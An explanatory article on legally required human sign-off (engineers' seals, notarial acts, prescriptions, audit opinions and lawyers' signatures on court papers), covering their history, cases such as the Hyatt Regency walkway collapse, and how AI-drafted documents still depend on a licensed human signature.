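# Licensed Professional Signatures and Notarization as Required Human Sign-Off

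## What a required professional signature does

A required professional signature is a signature, seal or certificate that a particular kind of human must put on a document before it, or the act it records, has legal effect. Engineers seal structural drawings, doctors sign prescriptions, auditors sign opinions on company accounts, lawyers sign court papers, and notaries certify the signatures on deeds. Such requirements are the exception. In England and Wales, people can make most contracts by word of mouth or by conduct, according to the Law Commission's *Electronic execution of documents* (2019), a study by the official law reform body. Lawmakers generally reserve formalities, the procedures that give a transaction legal effect, for matters they consider especially important.

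Software can now draft many of the documents that need a signature. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, Stephen Gallagher (2026), who has a background as an architect, tested 13 AI models on technical drawings, including a set for a simple house. The strongest models of spring 2026 could produce only crude, cartoonish drawings. By October, with skilled guidance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could produce permit-quality drawing sets for simple buildings. In structural engineering, *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) reviews systems in which language models turn a written description of a building into a structural analysis, generate a digital building model from a brief, or check such a model against the building code. Other programs draft prescriptions and assemble audit files. However good the draft is, it has no effect without a human signature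 where the law requires one.

### Four jobs

The guide to the United Nations' 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce lists three functions of a signature on paper: to identify a person, to make it certain that this person took part in the signing, and to tie the person to the content. The guide adds that people sometimes sign to associate themselves with a text that someone else wrote. Professionals do this every day with the work of their juniors, and now with the work of software. A licensed professional's signature can do four jobs, and much of the argument about automation depends on which of them matters in a given case.

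One purpose of a required professional signature is to establish the signer's identity. The Law Commission says that for any document, in ink or electronic, people should ask how they can be confident that the named person, not an impostor, signed it, and whether that person had the capacity and authority to sign. A professional's authority comes from a license, so an engineer's seal usually carries a license number that a clerk can look up.

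By signing, a professional also claims to have applied their training and judgment to the specific case, such as by considering whether a beam is undersized or a patient's combination of drugs is dangerous. The signature doesn't prove that they did, because it would look the same if they had never opened the file.

A required signature also creates a record. According to the Law Commission, formalities have an evidential purpose, to prove that a transaction took place and on what terms, and a labeling purpose, to show outsiders what kind of document they are looking at. A seal on building drawings serves both purposes, because the contractor can see from it which set is final and who issued it.

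Finally, the signature names someone whom a client can sue, a regulator can discipline or the state can prosecute. This job rests on some institutions that recur throughout the subject:

- A license is the state's permission to practice a profession. Applicants usually need a set education, an examination and often supervised experience, and people who practice without a license commit an offense.
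- A licensing board grants licenses, writes rules of practice and investigates complaints. In most US states its members come largely from the profession itself.
- Discipline is the board's penalty for breaking those rules. It runs from a reprimand or a fine to suspension or loss of the license, and the board can usually act before anyone has come to harm.
- Malpractice is a private claim for compensation. The client or patient must show that the professional owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care (what a reasonably careful member of the profession would have done) and so caused them a loss.

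A signature can do some of the four jobs without doing the others. An engineer who seals a stack of drawings unread, a practice known as rubber-stamping, is correctly identified, leaves a good record and can be sued, but falsely claims to have judged the work. A forger who copies that engineer's seal onto a sound design gives a false identity and exposes an innocent engineer to a lawsuit. Software can do some of the jobs well. It can keep a far more detailed record than a signature on paper, and it may analyze a frame more thoroughly than a tired engineer would. But it has no license that a board could revoke and no assets to pay damages. The company that made or used it may have to pay, but that takes a separate legal argument, whereas a signature establishes in advance who is responsible for the work.

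### Vouching for content and vouching for signing

An engineer who seals a drawing vouches for the design and asserts that she had responsible charge of it, meaning direct control and personal supervision. A prescriber who signs a prescription vouches that the drug is appropriate for the patient, though Utah began a trial in 2026 that waives this signature for some prescriptions. An auditor gives an opinion that a company's accounts present its finances fairly, and a lawyer certifies that a court paper has a basis in fact and law. None of these professionals guarantees the result. If a beam fails, a malpractice court will usually ask whether its designer took proper care.

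A notary in the United States vouches for much less. California requires a boxed notice at the top of the notary's certificate. According to the wording published by the California Secretary of State, the notary verifies only the signer's identity and "not the truthfulness, accuracy, or validity of that document." A notary may therefore properly notarize a ruinous contract or a letter full of errors. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2018), a model statute for US states, bars notaries who are not lawyers from drafting legal documents or giving legal advice.

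Much of a notary's work consists of two acts, the acknowledgment and the jurat. In an acknowledgment, a person declares before the notary that they signed a document for the purpose stated in it. The notary must determine that the person is who they claim to be and that the signature is theirs. The person may have signed the document earlier and elsewhere. In a jurat, which the model statute calls a verification on oath or affirmation, the person swears before the notary that the statements in the document are true. The signer, not the notary, vouches for the statements, at the risk of a perjury charge. California's jurat form, reproduced in Public.Law's *Government Code section 8202*, carries the same boxed notice as the acknowledgment.

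Both acts require the signer to appear personally before the notary, who can then identify the signer from earlier dealings, a passport or other government identification, or the oath of a credible witness. Meeting the signer also gives the notary a chance to notice confusion or coercion. When the Uniform Law Commission first drafted the provision, it considered live video inadequate for either purpose, but in 2018 it added a section that allows video under set conditions. The National Association of Secretaries of State's standards, which NASS (2023) reauthorized, now define appearance to include both physical closeness and approved communication technology.

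The US Supreme Court called notaries' duties "essentially clerical and ministerial" in *Bernal v. Fainter* (1984), when it struck down a Texas rule that only citizens could hold the office. The National Notary Association, the notaries' trade association, disputes that description in its 2024 paper *Digitally Disguised*, arguing that state laws now expect notaries to use discretion about a signer's identity, mental capacity and willingness. Under the model statute, a notary who is not satisfied that a signer is competent and willing may refuse to act, and needs no special expertise to do so. But according to the official comment, the notary has no duty to determine either matter. The certificate is therefore good evidence of who signed, but much weaker evidence that the signer understood the document or signed freely.

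A notary's work has similarly limited legal effect. The notary's signature and title are prima facie evidence (evidence that stands until disproved) that the signature is genuine and that the notary holds the office, so the parties don't have to call the notary to testify. They don't validate the document itself, which a court can still set aside for fraud. Most mistakes by the notary don't invalidate the notarial act either, although a court may undo one in which the notary or the notary's spouse had a direct interest. The state can instead penalize the notary by suspending or revoking the notary's commission, which serves as a license, and victims and prosecutors can still take the notary to court.

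In much of continental Europe and Latin America, a notary is a lawyer whom the state appoints to draft important private documents and make them official. Malavet (1996), in *Counsel for the Situation*, describes this civil-law notary as a legal professional who advises without taking a side, gives a transaction its proper legal form, keeps the permanent record, and faces professional, civil and criminal liability for failures in office. *Principles of the notarial function*, adopted in 2005 by the international union of these notaries (UINL), makes them solely responsible for their own drafting and gives their deeds a presumption of legality and accuracy that only a court can overturn. A civil-law notary therefore vouches for content, much as an engineer does. The shared name has harmed immigrants who mistook a US notary for a "notario publico" able to handle their legal affairs, and the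 model statute bars notaries who are not lawyers from using that title.

The number of notaries in each place reflects the difference between the two offices. Germany has about 7,000, according to *German Civil Law Notaries*, a guide from the federal chamber of notaries (Bundesnotarkammer). Michigan alone has more than 113,000 and commissions about 1,300 a month, according to the Michigan Department of State's *Notary services* page. That is roughly one notary for every 12,000 people in Germany and one for every 90 in Michigan.

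### The signatures on a new house

Suppose a builder in the US puts up a house on a sloping lot and sells it to a family that takes out a mortgage. The paperwork varies by state but will look something like this.

| Document | Who signs | Jobs the signature does | If software supplied the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary survey | Land surveyor, with a seal | All four | The house could cross the property line, and no surveyor would answer for it |
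| Structural drawings | Engineer, with a seal | All four | A wrong load or span could reach the site without any engineer having judged it |
| Building permit | Building official | Identity, judgment and record; the law often shields officials from suits | The review could repeat the errors of the software that drew the plans |
| Certificate of occupancy | Building official, after inspection | The same as for the permit | A family could move in although nobody had compared the house with the drawings |
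| Affidavit that the builder has paid the contractors | Builder, on oath; notary adds a jurat | The builder's signature names who answers for a lie; the notary's covers identity and record | Prosecutors might lack a valid oath on which to base a perjury charge |
| Mortgage | Buyers; notary adds an acknowledgment | For the notary, identity and record | The lender could lose its claim on the house to a rival creditor |
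| Deed | Builder; notary adds an acknowledgment | For the notary, identity and record | An impostor could sell the house, or the county could refuse to record the sale |

The table leaves out the architectural drawings because many states let an unlicensed person draw plans for an ordinary detached house. Building departments in those states ask for a seal only on the parts that need engineering, such as the foundation on a steep slope. An applicant there could therefore submit drawings like those in Gallagher's test for a permit without a professional signature.

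A machine's mistakes in structural drawings would be hard to spot. Realistic structural models often take hundreds to thousands of steps to build, while existing AI agents typically handle tasks with only a few, according to *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026), which also warns that minor errors can compromise safety. If a program gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete a 1,000-step model without a mistake only about 37% of the time. A house needs fewer steps than a tower, and the programs are improving quickly. Even so, *StructureClaw* (2026), which presents one such system, says the system does not replace professional judgment. An engineer can use these tools and still honestly seal the result if she controlled and checked the work. If the software applied the seal itself, the drawing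 would look the same to the permit official, who would have no way of knowing that no engineer had checked it.

The permit office might not catch the error either, particularly if it has automated its own review. One AI review tool was 87% accurate at finding completeness problems in applications and 92% accurate at assessing design compliance, according to Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026). Such a tool is useful for sending back applications with missing pages, but if it were the only check on a foundation's design, about one assessment in twelve would be wrong.

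The deed fails differently because it doesn't require an engineer's kind of judgment. The main danger is a stranger who poses as the owner, a fraud that the National Notary Association says long predates video calls. Software may well become better than a notary at spotting a fake driver's license, but the model statute defines a notary public as an "individual," which the Uniform Law Commission used to mean a human being and not a company or other entity. The provision that excuses a notary's mistakes does not cover someone with no authority to notarize. In a state with this statute, a machine's certificate would therefore be invalid even if the machine had identified the seller correctly. In most states the deed would still bind the builder and the family, but the county would not record it, and the family could lose the house to a later buyer who recorded first. In California, some deeds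 may not bind anyone without proper notarization, according to a Shasta County leaflet.

In England the family's deed would need a witness rather than a notary. The witness needs no license but must, in the Law Commission's view, be physically present when the seller signs. A machine would have far more to replace in Germany, where the law requires a notary for land sales and mortgages. The notary drafts the contract, advises both sides, and must refuse to proceed if either lacks capacity or has not understood the commitment. Borrowers can also agree in the notary's document to immediate enforcement, which lets the lender seize their assets without suing first.

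## Engineers' seals and prescribers' signatures, from 1907

In 1907, Wyoming passed the first American law licensing engineers. Its state engineer, Clarence Johnston, granted permits to use water, and applicants had to send him maps and plans of their ditches and reservoirs. Johnston found that lawyers, notaries and others with no training in engineering were drawing up these papers and signing them as engineers. Under the new law, anyone who practiced engineering or surveying for the public had to register with a board of examiners. Johnston later reported an astonishing improvement in the maps within a few months.

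Texas began requiring engineers to register with the state in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school in New London, in the East Texas oil field. The school had saved money by heating its building with waste gas from an oil company's pipeline. The gas had no smell. On March 18, gas that had leaked into the space under the floor exploded and killed about 300 people, most of them children. The legislature also required gas suppliers to add an odor to their gas that year. The odor dealt with the danger more directly, because it would warn people of a leak. Licensing could have helped only if the school had asked an engineer to look at its gas connection. Texas law now requires a licensed engineer to prepare the plans for any public works that involve engineering and public safety, with exceptions for small projects. By about 1950 every state had a law licensing engineers.

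### What an engineer must do before sealing

The state boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the licensing exams and publishes a Model Law for states to copy. The Model Law defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision," and NCEES's companion Model Rules turn that phrase into conditions that an engineer must meet, and document, before she seals a set of plans:

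1. The client asks the engineer for the work, or asks an employee at the engineer's own place of business. A drafting service can't sell a design and then look for an engineer to stamp it.
2. The engineer supervises the work from the start and contributes to it until it is complete.
3. She reviews the final documents.
4. She has the authority to change them, and makes whatever changes they need.

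Under these rules, an engineer who first sees a drawing on the day she seals it has not had responsible charge of it, no matter how carefully she reads it.

She then adds her seal, signature and the date. According to Ellis (2019), in *Professional Engineer Stamp Requirements for all 50 States*, a training company's guide, an engineer who seals a design claims not only responsible charge but also that she is competent in the subject and that the design meets the applicable codes. The claim about codes goes further than the reasonable care that malpractice courts usually expect.

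States differ most over work that someone else prepared. Utah lets an engineer seal her own plans and those that employees, associates or drafters prepared under her supervision. She may also seal plans by an engineer or architect licensed in any state, or by a person whom the law exempts from licensing. In those cases she must thoroughly review the plans against the law and professional standards, and correct them, before they go to a building official for a permit or to a client as final. If she is responsible for only part of a plan, she must mark which part. Utah land surveyors may seal only work they prepared or supervised.

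The NCEES rules require more than Utah's of an engineer who takes over another's design. She may keep the drafting, but she must compile her own complete design file, including the design criteria, calculations and code research, and she bears the burden of proving that she did. Under Utah's rule, careful checking can replace supervision in some cases, while the NCEES rules require her to redo the engineering. That is much more work when the original design took weeks and a review takes an afternoon.

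*Regulation in the AI Era* (Raybon, 2025), written by the executive director of Florida's engineering board, reports that Florida firms commonly outsource technical work to other states or countries. A Florida engineer must still oversee, review and seal that work. The board relies heavily on complaints to learn whether the engineer has done so. In the year to June 2025, it processed 192 complaints, issued 17 final orders, suspended two licenses and revoked none. Engineers renewed 41,603 licenses that year, or about 2,400 for every final order. The low number of orders could mean that engineers supervise carefully or that careless supervision is rarely discovered.

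### The Hyatt Regency walkways

During a dance on the evening of July 17, 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. The hotel had been open for about a year. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982), a study by the federal National Bureau of Standards, reports 113 deaths. Later accounts give 114.

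Gillum-Colaco (later GCE), a consulting engineering firm, had contracted to do all of the hotel's structural engineering. Jack Gillum was the engineer of record, the person who seals the structural drawings and is responsible for them. Daniel Duncan ran the project from day to day. The drawings covered the building's frame and included a sheet of steel details for the walkways. In that design, the second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. Long steel rods ran down from the roof through the beams of both, and each beam rested on nuts screwed onto the rods.

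The fabricator, Havens Steel, found this arrangement impractical to build and replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. The upper rod ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the lower rod ran from that beam to the second-floor walkway.

The change, though it looks minor on paper, doubled the load on the joint between the fourth-floor beam and its nut. Suppose each walkway puts a load P on each rod. With one long rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam holds up only the fourth-floor walkway, a load of P, and a separate nut further down holds up the second-floor walkway. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the nut under that beam must hold up both walkways, a load of 2P. The upper rod carries the same total load in both designs.

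Marshall and colleagues found that even with the original rods, the joint would have had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code, although it would have held the estimated 63 people on the two walkways that evening. The altered joint failed under at most 31% of the load that a joint built to code should have withstood. Kansas City's codes office had approved the original plans. The review records that investigators obtained dealt with fire protection for the walkways.

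Nobody had calculated whether the joint would hold. Duncan testified that he had meant the fabricator, Havens, to design it, but *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) recounts that his drawings did not give the loads Havens would have needed to do so. Havens thought the drawings showed a finished design for the joint. According to Hoke (2007), general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), Havens then passed its shop drawings, the detailed drawings used to cut and assemble steel, to an outside detailer because its workload had suddenly risen. The detailer also assumed that an engineer had designed the joint.

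The engineers could have caught the change when they received the shop drawings for approval. According to Texas A&M University's teaching case *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (2017), the firm received 42 drawings on February 16, 1979, and returned them with its review stamp on February 26. A technician had checked sizes and materials. The firm's policy required a more detailed check of joints like these, but neither Gillum nor Duncan reviewed the sheets that showed the change. The contractor and the architect also stamped the drawings as reviewed. Duncan received his Missouri license the day after the firm returned the drawings.

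Havens testified that it had also telephoned GCE to ask for approval of the two rods, but GCE denied receiving the call. The disciplinary tribunal and the courts found that Duncan had approved the change and recommended it to the architect without confirming that it was safe. Gillum told ASCE that he couldn't personally oversee every design. He was responsible for about ten engineers, who each supervised six or seven projects at a time, for a total of some 60 or 70 projects.

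Another warning came in October 1979, when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction. Gillum promised the owner a thorough check of the roof's members. The owner hired separate investigators, but their contract didn't require them to look beyond the roof collapse. The owner had also turned down three requests from GCE to pay for an on-site representative.

Missouri's licensing board brought disciplinary charges in 1984. After a 27-day hearing, the state tribunal issued 442 pages of findings in November 1985, and Gillum, Duncan and GCE lost their right to practice engineering in Missouri. Both men later practiced in other states. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the discipline.

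Gillum argued that industry custom allowed a structural engineer to leave the design of steel connections to the fabricator. The court replied that custom could not override the licensing statute. By sealing the plans, Gillum had become responsible for the whole engineering project, including its connections, "whether he in fact designs them himself or not." He remained responsible even if he delegated the work of designing or checking a joint. The statute then in force let an engineer limit his seal to particular documents by attaching a signed statement, but Gillum had not attached one. A later version of the provision, *Personal seal, how used, effect of* in the Missouri Revised Statutes (2005), still holds licensees personally responsible for the contents of the documents they seal.

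The engineers also pointed out that the rods themselves had not broken, so any faults in the rods' design had caused no harm. That point might have decided a negligence suit for damages, but the court held that causation was irrelevant in a disciplinary case, where the issue was the engineers' fitness to practice. It also held that the more dangerous a design is, the more care an engineer owes. Skipping a check might be inadvertence where nobody could get hurt, but on a walkway above a hotel lobby it amounted to "conscious indifference," and therefore gross negligence. The firm's internal policy counted against the firm because it showed that the engineers knew such joints needed a detailed check. The court also treated Gillum's refusal to accept responsibility as unprofessional conduct in its own right.

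The conduct committee of ASCE agreed that Gillum's seal made him responsible for every element of the structure and recommended expelling him from the society. ASCE's governing board found him "vicariously responsible" but not grossly negligent, and suspended him for three years. The board's view of his personal blame was reasonable, since Duncan, the detailer or the technician made most of the specific errors. But if each of them could rely on the others, as custom seemed to allow, nobody would have had to calculate the joint. The strict rule makes the engineer who seals the drawings responsible for that calculation, but it doesn't give an engineer with 60 projects more time to check them.

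Missouri's rules now require an engineer of record who delegates part of a design to give the specialty engineer complete design criteria in writing. The specialty engineer must prepare the work under her own immediate supervision, seal it, and return it to the engineer of record for review. Some clients go further. The University of Missouri's *Delegated Design*, a guide for its building projects, lets contractors design only typical steel connections and requires the university's own consultant to design any unusual detail, which would probably have included the Hyatt joint.

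### Engineering without a seal

Most engineers in the United States never seal anything, because by the usual estimate about one in five holds a license. The share is much higher among civil and structural engineers, whose drawings go to building officials, than among those who design cars, machinery or electronics. Most states have an industrial exemption, which lets a company's employees do engineering on its own products and plant without a license. Many also exempt utilities, and federal employees generally don't need a state license for federal work.

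Manufacturers argue that liability suits and safety regulators already hold companies accountable for their products, and that a car contains the work of so many engineers that one seal would mean little. Supporters of licensing reply that an employee with a license to protect is in a better position to refuse an unsafe order. A 2018 accident in Massachusetts gave them a strong example. A gas company was replacing old pipes north of Boston under a work plan that failed to account for sensors that controlled the pressure. High-pressure gas flooded into a low-pressure network, and the resulting fires and explosions killed one person and damaged more than 100 buildings. No licensed engineer had reviewed or sealed the plan, because the state exempted utility work. Federal investigators urged Massachusetts to remove the exemption, and by the end of the year it required an engineer's seal on such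 gas work. A seal would have forced a review, although a reviewer can still miss a critical flaw, as happened with the joint at GCE.

Software is the largest engineering field with almost no licensed practitioners. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and NCEES introduced a national exam in 2013. The exam drew 81 candidates over five sittings, and NCEES ended it after the April 2019 session. Few programmers had reason to take it, since customers and regulators seldom asked for a sealed program and the industrial exemption covered most employers. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had opposed licensing since about 2000, arguing that the field had no settled body of knowledge that could assure the public of safe software. A building official can therefore demand a seal on a structural drawing, but usually not on the program that calculated the loads.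 The engineer who seals the drawing is responsible for how she uses the program's results.

### Prescriptions and the pharmacist's second check

In the 1940s, drug manufacturers largely decided which of their products needed a prescription, and companies sometimes labeled the same drug differently. Congress replaced this system in 1951 with the Durham-Humphrey Amendment, sponsored by two pharmacists, Representative Carl Durham and Senator Hubert Humphrey. The amendment required a prescription for any drug that was unsafe to use without the supervision of a practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug."

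That phrase leaves the choice of practitioners to the states. They license doctors and dentists to prescribe and, to varying degrees, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and others. A state can therefore widen the group without a change to the federal statute. Utah's trial in 2026 made it a practical question whether a state could widen the group to include software.

The amendment doesn't require a signature, since a prescriber may phone an order to the pharmacist, who must promptly write it down. The federal rule for ordinary drugs mainly requires that a licensed person order the drug, and a signature is one way to prove that. State laws add their own requirements.

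Controlled substances, such as opioids, stimulants and sedatives, come under stricter rules. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs with a potential for abuse into five schedules. Schedule I contains drugs with no accepted medical use, and the others run from Schedule II, which includes oxycodone and most stimulants for attention deficit disorder, down to Schedule V. A prescriber must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) as well as hold a state license. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 1306.05, requires her to date and sign prescriptions on the day she issues them. Each prescription must include the patient's name and address, the drug, its strength, form and quantity, the directions for use, and the prescriber's name, address and registration number. She signs on paper as she would sign a check, or electronically under separate security rules.

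The same federal regulation has long let a secretary or other agent prepare a prescription for the prescriber's signature. The prescriber remains responsible if the prescription breaks the rules, and a pharmacist who fills a defective one is also liable. Unlike the NCEES rules, this provision sets no standard for how closely the signer must supervise the drafting.

Under 21 CFR 1306.04, the prescription is valid only if the prescriber issued it for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice, even if the signature is correct. The regulation puts the main responsibility on the prescriber and a "corresponding responsibility" on the pharmacist. A pharmacist who knowingly fills a sham prescription faces the same penalties as the person who wrote it. Two licensed professionals, usually with different employers, therefore check the prescription. The pharmacist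 can phone the prescriber, look for dangerous drug combinations, and refuse to fill the order.

Three firms had stamped the Hyatt shop drawings as reviewed, which gave a false impression of repeated checking. A pharmacist may be similarly tempted to assume that the doctor has done the thinking, but the doctor's signature doesn't excuse ignoring obvious signs of abuse. The pharmacist also doesn't examine the patient and often doesn't know the diagnosis, so an honest but mistaken prescription can easily pass. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove a doctor knew or intended that a prescription was unauthorized, so careless prescribing is mainly a matter for licensing boards and malpractice suits.

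### The in-person examination

Online pharmacies exposed a weakness in this system, because doctors could sign for patients they had never met. Ryan Haight died at 18 of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. According to DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), he had obtained it from an online pharmacy after a doctor who had never examined him in person prescribed it. In 2008 Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act, which made it illegal to prescribe controlled substances over the internet unless the practitioner had examined the patient in person at least once.

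The act thus required an in-person examination before the signature. An investigator can establish whether a doctor and patient were ever in the same room far more easily than whether the doctor thought hard about the case. But the requirement is crude. A single examination can support later online prescriptions, and an hour on video doesn't satisfy it even if the doctor learns a great deal.

Congress allowed seven forms of telemedicine without a prior examination. They cover patients in a registered hospital or clinic, patients in the presence of another registered practitioner, care through the Indian Health Service, public health emergencies, practitioners with a special registration, certain emergencies in the veterans' health system, and other circumstances regulators specify. The special registration was the obvious option for ordinary online practice, but the DEA didn't create one,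 even after Congress gave it a one-year deadline in 2018.

In March 2020, in response to the pandemic, DEA used the emergency exception to let practitioners prescribe controlled substances remotely to patients they had never examined in person. DEA and the health department have since extended this permission four times, most recently in a rule announced by DEA (2025) that runs through December 31, 2026. The temporary permission has been in effect for more than six of the 18 years since Congress passed the in-person rule.

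On December 2, 2026, DEA published a permanent replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates two special registrations (DEA, 2026). One covers drugs in Schedules III to V. The other adds Schedule II and is open to certain specialists. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists the eligible fields as psychiatry, hospice, palliative care, long-term care, pediatrics, neurology and oncology. Unless an exemption applies, registrants must also obtain a $55 DEA registration for each state where they treat patients. Practitioners who prescribe only to patients they have examined in person do not need any of these registrations.

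DEA's final rule temporarily lets doctors without the new registration keep prescribing remotely through August 15, 2027, so the in-person rule won't return for them in January. Practitioners who apply for the registration by that date may continue while they wait for a decision. The agency expects to open applications by June 15. Pharmacies must start reporting data on these prescriptions in 2028, and registrants in 2032.

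DEA received 6,475 comments on its January 2025 proposal and dropped some of its toughest parts. One would have capped remote prescriptions at half of a practitioner's Schedule II prescriptions. The American Psychiatric Association had warned that this cap could seriously disrupt care, according to Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth* (2026). Other commenters worried about overprescribing of stimulants. DEA also dropped a requirement that the prescriber and patient be in the same state for Schedule II drugs, and a nationwide check of prescription records, which the American Medical Association called impracticable in *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances*.

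Registrants must instead search the prescription databases of the patient's state, their own state, states that share data with either, and any other state where they have reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription. The search may reveal that a patient is collecting opioids from several doctors, but it can't show whether the patient needs the drug, so the practitioner who signs must still judge that. The proposal would also have required telemedicine platforms, the companies that connect patients with prescribers, to register with DEA. The agency dropped that requirement too, so the special registration doesn't regulate these companies, even though they may set the pace of the prescriber's work.

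## Signatures on audits, court papers and company filings, from 1933

In the spring of 1933, the US Senate held hearings on a bill to regulate the sale of new securities. Colonel Arthur Carter, president of New York's society of certified public accountants, urged senators to have independent accountants check the figures that companies gave to investors. When a senator asked who would audit the accountants, Carter replied, "Our conscience."

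The Securities Act of 1933 required a company that wanted to sell securities to the public to file a registration statement, including accounts that an independent accountant had certified. In Section 11 of the act, Congress also let investors sue the accountant if those accounts were materially false, meaning wrong in a way that would matter to a reasonable investor.

Section 11 is harsher on professionals than ordinary malpractice law, under which the client must prove carelessness. An investor who sues under Section 11 must show that the certified accounts contained a material misstatement, but usually doesn't need to have read them. The accountant must then prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts. They can also reduce the damages by proving that something else drove down the security's price. The section also covers engineers, appraisers and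 other experts who consent to being named as having prepared or certified part of the filing.

A federal court in New York applied the section to an audit firm in *Escott v. BarChris* (1968). BarChris built bowling alleys and went bankrupt about 17 months after it sold bonds to the public. Its auditor was Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, one of the largest firms in the country. But the employee who did much of the work was on his first job as a senior accountant, was not yet certified, and had no experience with the bowling industry. Shortly before the sale, he spent about 20 hours checking whether anything important had changed since the audit. He questioned BarChris's managers but did not verify their answers. The court found that his review fell below the profession's standards, so the firm could not prove it had investigated reasonably.

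### What an audit opinion asserts

Public company auditors largely regulated themselves until 2002. That year, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to inspect and discipline auditors.

*AS 3101*, the PCAOB's standard for audit reports, sets out what an auditor asserts in a clean, or unqualified, opinion. The main claim is that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, results and cash flows under a named set of accounting rules. The auditor also states that management is responsible for the accounts and that the audit examined evidence "on a test basis," meaning the auditors checked samples rather than every transaction. If they find a serious problem, they may have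 to give a qualified or adverse opinion, or decline to give one.

An auditor must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether caused by error or fraud. The PCAOB defines this as a high level of assurance, but not an absolute one. Some auditors have been reluctant to stress their responsibility for finding fraud. The SEC staff statement *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* called it "deeply concerning" that auditors began by describing the limits of that responsibility, and said this attitude could make them less skeptical. Even a correct audit opinion is no assurance that the business is sound or its shares are worth the price.

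In the United States, the audit firm signs the report. The report must also give the firm's city, the date, and the year the firm began auditing the company, but it doesn't have to name any individual. Most other rich countries require a name. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* (Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois, 2024) reports that the European Union adopted a signature rule in 2006, and that France and Germany had already been naming partners for decades.

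In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires the individual who leads a firm's audit to sign in their own name on the firm's behalf. The requirement applies to financial years that began on or after April 6, 2008. Under the act, being named does not expose this person to any additional civil liability, so signing puts their reputation at risk more than their money.

### What the partner and the second reviewer must do

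The engagement partner is the individual auditor who leads an audit and is responsible for it within the firm. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), which applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2024, requires the partner to assign the work to suitable people and supervise them. The partner must also determine that the team planned and performed the audit well enough to obtain reasonable assurance, and that it dealt properly with significant findings. Before the firm gives its opinion, the partner must determine that the main judgments behind it are appropriate and supported by enough evidence. The partner must also confirm that the auditors have given the company's audit committee, and anyone else entitled to it, the information the rules require.

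These duties resemble an engineer's responsible charge, but on a larger scale. A multinational's audit can involve many offices and several firms, and the firm that signs may do only part of the work. The partner can't recheck every sample and depends heavily on the audit file, where the team records its evidence and reasoning. AS 1000 came with a related change that cut the deadline for completing the file from 45 days after the report to 14. The shorter deadline doesn't stop a partner from signing before reading the file, but the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024) states that it leaves less opportunity to alter the file improperly.

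A second auditor, the engagement quality reviewer, must approve the report before the client may use it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, the reviewer must know enough to have led the audit and must be independent of the company. Except at some small firms, the reviewer may not have led either of the company's previous two audits. The reviewer questions the partner leading the audit and reads documents on the main risks and judgments, the errors the team found, and the firm's own independence. If the reviewer knows that the team lacked sufficient evidence or reached the wrong overall conclusion, they may not approve the report. The partner remains responsible for the audit.

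A quality reviewer checks the first signer's work much as a pharmacist checks a doctor's prescription, but has access to more of the evidence and is less independent of the first signer. The reviewer is often another partner in the same firm, so the two may share profits and will probably work together again.

In 2022, PCAOB inspectors criticized quality reviews at 42% of the firms they inspected, up from 37% in 2020 (O'Bannon, 2023, *PCAOB Report Highlights Rising Audit Deficiencies Related to Engagement Quality Reviews*). The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) describes reviewers who lacked the necessary competence, reviews without proper documentation, reports issued without the reviewer's approval, and audits with no review at all. Because the 42% is a share of firms rather than audits, small and large firms carry equal weight, and a single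 poor review could be enough for a firm to be counted. A firm that skips the review can still issue a report that looks normal to investors, as BF Borgers did for many clients before the SEC shut it down in 2024.

### Lawyers' signatures on court papers

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force since 1938, requires at least one lawyer to sign, in their own name, every complaint, motion and similar paper filed in federal court. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer or party promptly corrects the omission.

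Under the original rule, a lawyer's signature certified that they had read the document, believed there was good ground to support it, and had not filed it to cause delay. A court could discipline a lawyer for a willful violation, but the judge first had to decide what the lawyer had honestly believed, and courts rarely punished anyone. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 concluded that the original had not deterred abuse.

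The 1983 version of Rule 11 required a "reasonable inquiry" into the facts and the law before signing. An honest belief was no longer enough if a little checking would have shown it to be wrong. Judges who found a violation now had to penalize the signer, the client or both, often by making them pay the other side's legal fees.

*Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991) shows how little checking could expose a mistaken claim in court. Business Guides planted false details in its trade directories to catch copiers. It accused a competitor of copying and gave the court a list of ten planted errors that it said had turned up in the competitor's directory. The judge's law clerk telephoned the businesses concerned and found within an hour that nine of the ten listings contained no error. The Supreme Court upheld a penalty of nearly $14,000 against Business Guides, whose representatives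 had signed court papers, even though the company had acted in good faith.

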